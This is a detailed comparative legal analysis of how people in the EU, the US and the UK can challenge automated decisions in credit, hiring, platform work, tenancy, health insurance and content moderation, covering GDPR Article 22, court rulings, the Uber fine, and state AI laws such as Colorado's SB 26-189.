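Article 22 of the GDPR, which the UK replaced in February 2026, still applies in the EU. It restricts some fully automated decisions, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must offer human review. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, decisions using sensitive data, such as health data, require explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

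Europe's data protection authorities read Article 22 of the GDPR, on solely automated decisions, as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects. This matters in recruitment, where an applicant rarely knows enough to object in time. In guidance from 2017, the authorities also said that human involvement must be more than a token review.

The SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) closed a gap that arose when one company scored a person and another acted on the score. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had given a woman a low score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it answered only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender did not know how the score worked, so if SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed her an explanation. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held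 that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The same reasoning could apply to a developer whose software scores job applicants, if employers mostly follow the scores. This would partly solve the problem of split responsibility, because the applicant would have a claim against the company that understands the system. But the applicant would have to show how heavily the employer relied on the score, and the employer holds that evidence.

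In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in an automated decision, so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. It might be enough to tell them how different data would have changed the result, but giving them only a formula is not.

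Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrets protected the information. The Court ruled that a company cannot simply refuse on that ground. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. The teachers who went to court in Houston had no such procedure. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

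Sargeant writes in *Mind the Gap*, an article about credit scoring, that the ruling largely ended a long debate over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. But an explanation, like the personal data an applicant can request, covers only one person, so it helps more with a factual error than with discrimination.

A person who gets no answer can complain for free to the data protection authority in their own country. That authority has to handle the complaint and report its progress or outcome within three months, and the person can go to court if it does not. Article 85 of the AI Act imposes no such duties. A data protection authority can order a company to supply an explanation or a human review, but it cannot make an employer hire someone or a landlord accept a tenant. Only courts can award damages under the GDPR.

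Borrowers have more protection under the revised Consumer Credit Directive. Sargeant notes that it requires lenders to clearly explain an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks. The directive also gives borrowers a right to human review and requires states to provide out-of-court dispute procedures.

### The Commission's plan to rewrite Article 22

The Digital Omnibus that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 would amend the GDPR, but unlike the Digital Omnibus on AI, it has not passed. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The proposal would also state that an organisation may let software decide alone even if a human could have made the decision.

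That last point would matter most for the contract exception. An employer now struggles to show that automation is necessary if a recruiter could have read the applications. Under the proposal, the fact that a person could have made the decision would no longer count against the employer. The change would bring the EU closer to the UK's position, though the applicant would probably keep the right to a human review afterwards. In mid-October 2026, Rijo still described Article 22 in its original form, with the ban and its three exceptions. The omnibus on AI did not change the article.

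### The 825 million euro Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for breaking Article 22. The case had taken six years.

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed a collective complaint on behalf of 171 Uber drivers with the CNIL, the French data protection authority, and added to it in 2021. The drivers had needed help from PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, to request the data behind decisions about their work. Because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, the investigation went to the Dutch authority under the GDPR's rules on cross-border cases.

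The drivers complained about losing access to their accounts, and with it their income. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, describes how Uber's systems suspended drivers they flagged as taking needless detours to raise fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) records that suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation, while the other ground, low customer ratings, led to either temporary or permanent deactivation.

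The AP found that no human took part in these decisions between 2018 and 2022, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. The AP confirmed that Uber has since ended the practice.

Uber disputes the central finding. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could contest them. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and leaves out drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers lost income. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has not published a total.

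The fine reflects Uber's size more than the number of drivers. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed a little under half of that. Reuters called it the second-largest GDPR fine so far.

None of this money goes to the drivers, because fines go to the Dutch state. Neither the CNIL's announcement nor the European Data Protection Board's official summary from October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, mentions any payment to them. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation. A free ombudsman awarded Mr M only £100 from Bank of Scotland, but he did not have to sue.

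Uber has appealed, and according to the Board's summary, no court has yet given a final ruling. The same French complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data to the United States. Uber is contesting those too. According to an analysis from May 2026 cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or were still being contested.

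The Dutch data protection authority imposed fines in only 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023, and in July 2026 the European Data Protection Board warned that growing numbers of complaints were stretching authorities across the EU. Unlike the 171 drivers, a single applicant rejected by a mid-sized employer usually has no national organisation to file a complaint for them and no specialist group to obtain the evidence.

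Pay raises a harder question under Article 22 than deactivation. In September 2026 the group Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court over the software that sets pay and allocates work. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the action covers drivers in seven countries, including the UK, and puts UK drivers' average loss at £5,300 a year since 2021. The claimants say that the system breaches privacy law, according to *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026). Closing an account plainly has a significant effect on a driver, but a slightly lower fare may not, and the drivers' losses come from thousands of small decisions.

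### Appeals against online platforms

The EU has created something close to an ombudsman for decisions by online platforms. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers decisions to remove a user's post, restrict its visibility, or suspend or close an account. The platform must give reasons and say whether it used automated means. The user has at least six months to appeal to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the appeal by automated means alone.

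A user who loses, or who prefers not to wait, can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform bears the main cost even if it wins, unless the user acted in bad faith. The body normally has 90 days to decide. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

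People mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, so that rate does not mean platforms get half of all their decisions wrong. The numbers are also tiny compared with the millions of moderation decisions the large platforms make every day. The Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin-based dispute body, received nearly 10,000 disputes in roughly its first ten months, but most fell outside its remit. It ruled against the platform in over three quarters of its decisions, partly because it finds for the user by default when a platform does not hand over the disputed content.

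The main weakness is that the body's decision does not bind the platform, whereas the Financial Ombudsman Service's can bind a bank. The law requires the platform to engage with the body in good faith, but if it ignores the decision, the user has to go to court. Most small platforms are exempt from these rules.

Under the Digital Services Act, dispute bodies report their caseloads and results to national regulators each year, and the regulators must periodically identify recurring shortcomings in how the bodies work. A regulator that saw one platform lose most of its account cases would have a reason to examine the platform's software, though it would not be required to.

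### Human review for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, which EU states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, would have changed the outcome for many of the Uber drivers. It covers people who work through digital labour platforms, including the genuinely self-employed. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, so platforms can no longer rely on the contract and consent exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR for these decisions.

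The worker must receive written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect. They can also ask the platform to explain or review any significant decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, offer adequate compensation.

The French drivers did not get compensation without a lawsuit. The platform reviews its own decision first, and a worker who disagrees with the result still has to go to an authority or a court. Data protection authorities enforce the rules on automated management, with the same strengths and limits as under the GDPR. There is also the familiar risk that a manager approves the software's suspensions in seconds.

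A directive takes effect through national legislation, so workers in a state that misses the deadline for passing that legislation generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. The directive also does not protect ordinary employees, so a courier who works through an app has stronger rights against a bad rating than a warehouse worker whose employer uses similar software.

### Decisions that remain uncovered

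The table below lists the decisions that still have no free route to a binding remedy in most EU countries. National law varies, especially on labour inspectorates and ombudsmen, so the entries describe the usual position. "AI authority" means the market surveillance authority under the AI Act, whose main powers over high-risk uses start in December 2027. National equality bodies also take discrimination complaints about every decision listed, but EU law lets states decide whether these bodies' findings are binding.

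| Decision | Who supervises? | Who hears a complaint free of charge? | Who can order a remedy? | Who is placed to spot a faulty system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Data protection authority; AI authority | Data protection authority, on personal data | Courts; data protection authority, for an explanation or human review | Employer and developer; AI authority, if it investigates |
| Rating and dismissal of ordinary employees | Data protection authority; labour inspectorate; AI authority | Data protection authority, on personal data; labour inspectorate, on some working conditions | Labour courts | Employer; AI authority, if it investigates |
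| Platform workers' pay and accounts | Data protection authority; labour authorities | The platform itself; data protection authority | Courts; the platform, after its own review | Platform; data protection authority, from group complaints |
| Private tenant selection | Data protection authority | Data protection authority, on personal data | Courts; data protection authority, for an explanation or human review | Screening company |
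| Shop facial recognition | Data protection authority; AI authority | Data protection authority | Courts; data protection authority, which can order the shop to delete data | Shop and its supplier |
| Platform account bans | National digital services regulator; Commission, for the largest platforms | The platform, then a certified dispute body | Courts | Platform; regulators, from the dispute bodies' reports |
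| Welfare and tax checks | Data protection authority; AI authority, for welfare | National ombudsman, who usually only recommends | Administrative courts | The department that runs the check |
| Education software | Education authorities; AI authority | Varies by country | Administrative or civil courts | School or university; developer |
| Advice from general chatbots | AI Office, mainly on transparency and the underlying models | Data protection authority, on personal data | Courts | Developer |

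## Decisions without a sector regulator in the United States

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR and no equivalent of the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service. But two statutes from the 1970s give people a specific reason for a refusal or a copy of the data behind it, which people in the UK often struggle to get. Both statutes apply whether a person or a model made the decision.

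### When a lender refuses credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age. Its detailed rules, known as Regulation B, also oblige lenders to send an adverse action notice, which US law requires after a refusal of credit or a refusal that rests on a consumer report. If the British loan applicant lived in Ohio, she would have these rights:

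1. The lender must tell her its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application.
2. The notice must give the main reasons for the refusal, or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to answer.
3. The notice must name the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance with the Act.
4. If the lender breaks these rules or discriminates, she has five years to sue. She can claim her losses, up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and her lawyer's fees.

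The reasons have to be specific. A lender can say that her income is too low for the amount she requested, but not merely that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. Regulation B makes no exception for complex models. Bank of Scotland's answer to Mr R, that it did not know the reason, would break the law in the United States.

Sargeant recommends that the UK adopt a similar right to reasons for both human and automated decisions. She argues that lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate. That seems plausible for a prejudiced loan officer, but less so for a model. "Too little credit history" can be a true reason for refusing one applicant even if the model's use of credit history excludes far more people from one ethnic group than another.

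The Act does not give her a right to human review. She can complain for free to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, but it forwards complaints to the lender for a reply and does not rule on them. An American borrower is therefore more likely than a British one to learn why a lender refused her, but less likely to get an independent ruling without going to court.

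### When the refusal rests on a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports that specialist companies compile about people for decisions on credit, insurance, jobs or housing. These companies, which the Act calls consumer reporting agencies, include credit bureaus, background checkers and tenant-screening firms.

Suppose a landlord rejects a woman because a screening report lists the eviction of someone else with her name. The landlord must tell her which company supplied the report, that she can get a free copy if she asks within 60 days, and that she can dispute its contents. If the landlord used a credit score, the notice must include the score and the main factors that lowered it. The landlord does not have to give a reason for the rejection, so the woman has to find the mistake in the file herself.

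Once she disputes the entry, the screening company normally has 30 days to investigate, free of charge, and must delete or correct anything it finds wrong or cannot verify. She can also ask it to send the correction to anyone who received the report for housing purposes in the previous six months. The landlord does not have to reconsider, and may have let the flat by then.

Employers need an applicant's written permission to obtain a report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. This gives the applicant a chance to correct a mistake while the job is still open.

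The woman can sue the screening company if it did not take reasonable care over accuracy or did not properly investigate her dispute. If it broke the law willfully, she can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a financial loss, and possibly punitive damages. If it was only careless, she has to prove her losses. Most courts have held that individuals cannot sue over a missing adverse action notice, so enforcement is left to regulators. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court also barred people from suing for damages in federal court over an error in a credit file that the bureau had never sent to anyone.

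### Automated decisions outside both statutes

A rejected job applicant usually has no redress under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers only credit, or the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which applies only when the employer uses a report from an outside company. If the employer's software scores the CV he sent in, neither law requires the employer to notify him, give a reason or correct anything.

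The law is less clear when a software vendor adds data from other sources and sells the employer a score. In October 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that such scores could count as consumer reports, which would have given applicants access to the vendor's files on them. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with 66 other documents. The statute has not changed, so a court could still decide that these scores are consumer reports.

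The two laws also don't cover an employer's own productivity ratings, a platform's decision to suspend an account, a shop's facial recognition match or a chatbot's advice. Welfare claimants have better protection because the Constitution and federal law often entitle them to a hearing, where a hearing officer can restore lost benefits.

For most other people, the main federal protection is discrimination law. A job applicant can complain for free to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), and must do so before suing over most kinds of discrimination. The EEOC can investigate, demand the employer's records, try to negotiate a settlement and take the employer to court, but it cannot itself order a private employer to pay. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has a stronger process for tenants. If HUD finds reasonable cause to believe that a landlord discriminated,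 it brings the case, and an administrative judge can award damages.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Both agencies used to accept complaints based on disparate impact, meaning liability for a practice that has unequal results for a protected group, even without proof that anyone intended them. The employer or landlord can defend the practice by showing a legitimate need for it. These claims matter especially for software, since a model trained on past hiring decisions can reject more women than men without anyone at the company intending it.

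In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and in January 2026 HUD proposed deleting its own regulation on the subject.

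The CFPB went furthest in credit. Its final rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July, removes disparate impact from Regulation B. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* says this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulator had interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as not allowing disparate impact claims. It adds that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* strongly criticises. The rule's three main changes do not concern adverse action notices, so borrowers should still receive reasons.

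Whether individuals can still bring disparate-impact claims in court varies by field. Congress wrote these claims into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised them in housing law in 2015, so agencies cannot abolish them there. The Supreme Court has never settled the question for credit, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

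Even when applicants can still sue, they no longer have the EEOC to investigate for them. The agency can require an employer to show how its software treated thousands of applicants. Without its help, applicants can demand that evidence only after filing a lawsuit, and they need some evidence to file a credible one.

### Federal moves against state AI laws

States have passed their own laws on automated decisions, and the Trump administration has tried to limit them. On 11 December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to address how state laws that require changes to accurate AI outputs can conflict with federal law, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement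 on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026).

The FTC published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 1 July 2026. The agency argued that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers its AI system's output against their reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. It accepted that a company may be able to avoid the problem by being truthful about its model's aims.

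The argument fits laws on automated decisions poorly. According to the executive order, Colorado's original law made companies "embed ideological bias" in their models, but Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the law did not expressly require this, though it did require measures against discrimination. The law that replaced it mainly requires notices, corrections and human review, which a company can provide without changing what its model produces. The privacy group EPIC (2026) told the FTC that the agency has no authority to override state laws. Still, Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) warns that the FTC's statement leaves businesses uncertain about how to comply.

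An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. A bipartisan House draft released in June 2026 would impose a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording might still allow state laws about how employers and landlords use the models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a broader override of state AI laws.

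### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, was one of the first broad state laws on AI, and it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, and legislators later moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law in federal court, which blocked enforcement with a temporary order on 27 April 2026. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the law while its replacement was pending.

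Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's AI Act, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The original law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems every year. The new law drops both duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

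The remaining protections are individual rights. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions on jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies if the software's output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. A recruiter's sign-off therefore does not exempt a decision from the law, although it can in the UK.

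A job applicant in Denver would have three protections. The employer must give notice that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting him, it must describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it, and explain how he can find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. He can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a trained person with the power to overturn the decision review it.

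The law limits each of these rights. He can correct a wrong employment date but not the score that the software gave him. The employer has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 10,000 applicants for 100 jobs will probably argue that reviewing thousands of rejections would not be reasonable. It can also withhold trade secrets if it tells him that it is doing so.

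Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. His office accepts complaints, but the law does not require it to investigate them or tell complainants the result. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the new work would take 0.4 of one full-time employee.

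The draft rules of 6 October suggest that enforcement will be lenient at first. The attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise would not bind the office later and asked for at least twelve months to comply. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that other business groups also complained about the short timetable at the hearing on 26 October. At the same hearing, EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

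People cannot sue under the new law, but they keep their existing right to sue for discrimination. In those suits, the new law helps when responsibility is split between the developer and the deployer. A court can hold both liable and divide the fault between them, and neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

Colorado's law has wide exemptions. It does not cover content moderation or fraud prevention, so a banned social media user or a shopper with a fraud flag has no redress under it. It covers work only where there is, or may be, an employer-employee relationship, which excludes drivers who are genuinely independent contractors. General chatbots are mostly outside it too, though a second Colorado law, also in force from January 2027, requires chatbot operators to have procedures for users at risk of suicide. According to the Colorado Attorney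 General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, this second law also bars operators from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services.

### California's two sets of rules

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions that also apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, finds that they cover fewer systems than Colorado's but give people more protection when they apply. California's rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only software that makes a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

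A business covered by the rules must tell people before it uses the software, explain on request how it processed their data, and either let them opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. There is a large exception for job applicants. An employer need not offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the software only to assess ability to do the job and the software does this without unlawful discrimination. The employer is the first to judge whether it meets these conditions, and the applicant has little means of checking. Someone who thinks a business has broken the rules can complain to the California Privacy Protection Agency or the state attorney general, but cannot sue, because the underlying privacy law allows private lawsuits only over data breaches.

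Since October 2025, regulations under California's civil rights law have made clear that the law's ban on employment discrimination covers automated hiring and management tools. Employers must keep the data from these tools for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias. A worker can file a free complaint with the state's Civil Rights Department and then sue. The four-year rule could matter most, because it preserves evidence that an employer might otherwise delete before a rejected applicant suspects discrimination.

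### Illinois, Texas and New York City

Laws that took effect in Illinois and Texas on 1 January 2026 differ on whether they require intent to discriminate. Illinois HB 3773 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and bans using postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. Employers must also tell workers and applicants that they use AI for these decisions. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits AI systems only if someone develops or deploys them with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Private employers in Texas do not have to tell applicants that they use AI.

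Illinois and Texas differ as much on redress. An Illinois worker can complain for free to the state's Department of Human Rights. If the case reaches the Illinois Human Rights Commission, the commission can order the employer to hire or reinstate the worker and pay compensation. For discrimination, this comes closer to closing the redress gap than anything available to job applicants in England. The Texas law requires the attorney general to run an online complaints page, but only he can enforce the law, and he must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

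Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to choose candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not ban tools with low ratios.

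The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Candidates can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, but few have. The department can fine the employer up to $1,500 per violation.

| Law | Applies from | Who may complain, and to whom? | Can individuals sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Anyone affected, to the attorney general | Not under this law; existing discrimination claims remain |
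| California privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | California residents, to the privacy agency or attorney general | No |
| California employment rules | 1 October 2025 | Workers and applicants, to the Civil Rights Department | Yes, after complaining |
| Illinois HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Workers and applicants, to the Department of Human Rights | Yes, after complaining |
| Texas AI law | 1 January 2026 | Consumers, to the attorney general | No |
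| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 (enforcement) | Candidates and employees, to the consumer and worker department | The law creates no clear new claim; existing discrimination claims remain |

### Health insurance denials

Health insurers use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Unlike recruitment, health insurance has several regulators, and the dispute is about which of them controls the software and how strictly.

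State insurance departments supervise policies that insurers sell in their state. The federal Department of Labor oversees plans that employers fund themselves, which cover roughly two thirds of workers with insurance through their job. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating these plans. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) supervises Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for people over 65. A Californian's protection therefore depends on who pays for the plan. Since 2025, California law has required a doctor or other qualified clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity, but that law does not bind employers that fund their own plans.

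The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has changed direction more than once. Since 2024, its rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances rather than rely on a general prediction. It proposed specific safeguards for AI in late 2024, then declined to adopt them in April 2025. In January 2026 it began a six-state pilot that uses AI to check some treatments before traditional Medicare pays for them. CMS pays the technology companies a share of the money saved, which gives them a reason to recommend refusals, although a clinician must make the final decision to refuse.

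Patients whose insurers deny coverage have a better route to redress than almost anyone else in this comparison. In most private plans, a patient who has appealed to the insurer can take a denial based on medical judgement to an independent reviewer, for free or a small fee. The reviewer's decision binds the insurer. But few patients appeal at all, and those who sue over an employer's plan can usually recover only the cost of the treatment, not compensation for harm the delay caused.

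The reviewer asks whether the patient needed the treatment and, like the Financial Ombudsman Service, does not test the model. Colorado's new law will add little here because it largely exempts health insurers.

### Answers that depend on the state

An asterisk in the table below marks an answer that depends on the state, or sometimes the city. State attorneys general take most kinds of consumer complaints but rarely resolve individual disputes, so the table lists them only where few other bodies have a role.

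| Decision | Who supervises? | Who hears a complaint free of charge? | Who can order a remedy? | Who is placed to spot a faulty system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (comparison) | CFPB; banking regulators | CFPB, which passes it to the lender | Courts | Lender; regulators, if they examine the model |
| Recruitment | EEOC; state civil rights agency* | EEOC or state agency*, on discrimination | Courts, for discrimination; state civil rights commission* | Employer and developer; independent auditor* |
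| Rating and dismissal of employees | EEOC; state civil rights agency* | EEOC or state agency*, on discrimination | Courts, for discrimination; state civil rights commission* | Employer |
| Platform workers' pay and accounts | State or city labour agency* | The platform itself; labour agency* | Courts or private arbitrators; labour agency* | Platform |
| Private tenant selection | HUD; CFPB and FTC, on screening reports | HUD, on discrimination; screening company, on errors in its report | HUD's administrative judges, for discrimination; courts | Screening company |
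| Shop facial recognition | FTC; attorney general* | Attorney general* | Courts* | Shop and its supplier |
| Platform account bans | No dedicated body | The platform itself, if it allows appeals | Courts, rarely | Platform |
| Welfare and tax checks | Federal and state agencies that run the programmes | State hearing officer, for welfare; Taxpayer Advocate Service, for federal tax | State hearing officer, for welfare; courts | The agency that runs the check |
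| Education software | State education department*; federal Education Department, on discrimination | Federal Education Department, on discrimination | Courts | School or university; developer |
| Health insurance denials | State insurance department*; Department of Labor; CMS | The insurer, then usually an independent reviewer | Independent reviewer; courts | Insurer; regulators, if they audit |
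| Advice from general chatbots | FTC; attorney general* | Attorney general* | Courts | Developer |

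## The case that existing law already reaches these decisions

Some existing law applies to most automated decisions, even those that no sector regulator covers. An employer that screens CVs with software must comply with data protection and equality law in Leeds, and with federal discrimination law in Ohio. Many ministers and regulators conclude that governments do not need a new AI body and should make existing laws work.

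Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, defended this view before the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026, when he was a junior minister. The committee noted in its September report that he became minister of state in July and now attends Cabinet, so his opinion probably counts for more now.

### Why the tool should not matter

The argument starts with the legal duties of whoever makes the decision. An employer that unlawfully discriminates against disabled applicants breaches the Equality Act whether a recruiter, a spreadsheet or a machine-learning model screened them.

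A law that applies whatever tool is used has a practical advantage over one written for AI. An AI law has to define AI, and organisations near the edge of the definition will argue that they fall outside it. The EU's right to an explanation may not cover a simple clocking-in rule for this reason. Lord Murray, a member of the committee, asked Narayan about an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had used to look for benefit fraud and that had produced discriminatory results. Narayan could not remember whether it was an AI model or a linear regression, a much older statistical method. The difference did not matter legally, because the equality duty on public bodies covers both.

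Harms also differ from one sector to another. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI covers things as different as live facial recognition and general-purpose chatbots. Judging whether a lender treated a borrower fairly takes knowledge of lending, and judging a police stop takes knowledge of policing. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said the debate is about whether AI is like electricity, which each sector's regulator handles where it causes problems, or like medicines, which need their own regulator. Narayan thought AI was much more like the internet than a medicine.

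Where no sector regulator exists, economy-wide regulators can act. William Malcolm of the ICO said the ICO's remit covers personal data anywhere in the AI supply chain, from the training of a model to a health app on someone's phone. He called data protection law technology neutral, and Breeze described the laws that Ofcom enforces in the same way. Four regulators that cooperate on digital matters, the ICO, Ofcom, the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), agree that existing law applies even to AI agents, according to Ashurst's *DRCF*. The CMA, which enforces consumer law, repeated the point in its March 2026 guidance on agents, according to SCL's *When AI Acts*.

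The courts may also be able to apply existing law to these decisions. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of legal experts that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, report that the taskforce looked at liability for harm caused by AI and saw no need for reform. It accepted that there were few precedents, but thought the principles of contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) were flexible enough for new situations.

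A new regulator would duplicate much of this. If a bank's model unfairly refused loans to women, the FCA, the ICO and the EHRC could already all take an interest. A fourth body would compete with them for engineers and might reach a different answer on the same facts. According to Computer Weekly, the regulators preferred a coordinating body to a single super-regulator. They have an interest in keeping their own remits, but Breeze's reasoning does not depend on that. He wanted any coordinating body to pass a case to Ofcom where Ofcom had the expertise.

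American officials made the same argument in 2023. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, joined the heads of three other federal enforcement bodies in a statement on automated systems and said that existing law contains no exemption for AI. The statutes still contain none. But since 2025 the EEOC and other agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability, so an applicant rejected by biased software has nearly the same legal rights as in 2023 but much less help in using them.

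### What the minister said about redress

Lord Murray asked Narayan whether the UK's arrangements for redress were sufficient. They have to be if the UK is to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which it had signed but not ratified. Narayan listed several routes:

- Someone who suffers loss or injury can sue for compensation in contract or tort.
- Someone whose personal data an organisation has misused can ask to see the data and complain to the ICO.
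- Internet users can flag illegal or harmful content, and Ofcom can act if the platform's systems are at fault.
- Workers can use employment law.

Lord Murray observed that the employment route also meant litigation. None of the bodies on the minister's list could both hear a rejected job applicant free of charge and order the employer to put right a bad but non-discriminatory rejection.

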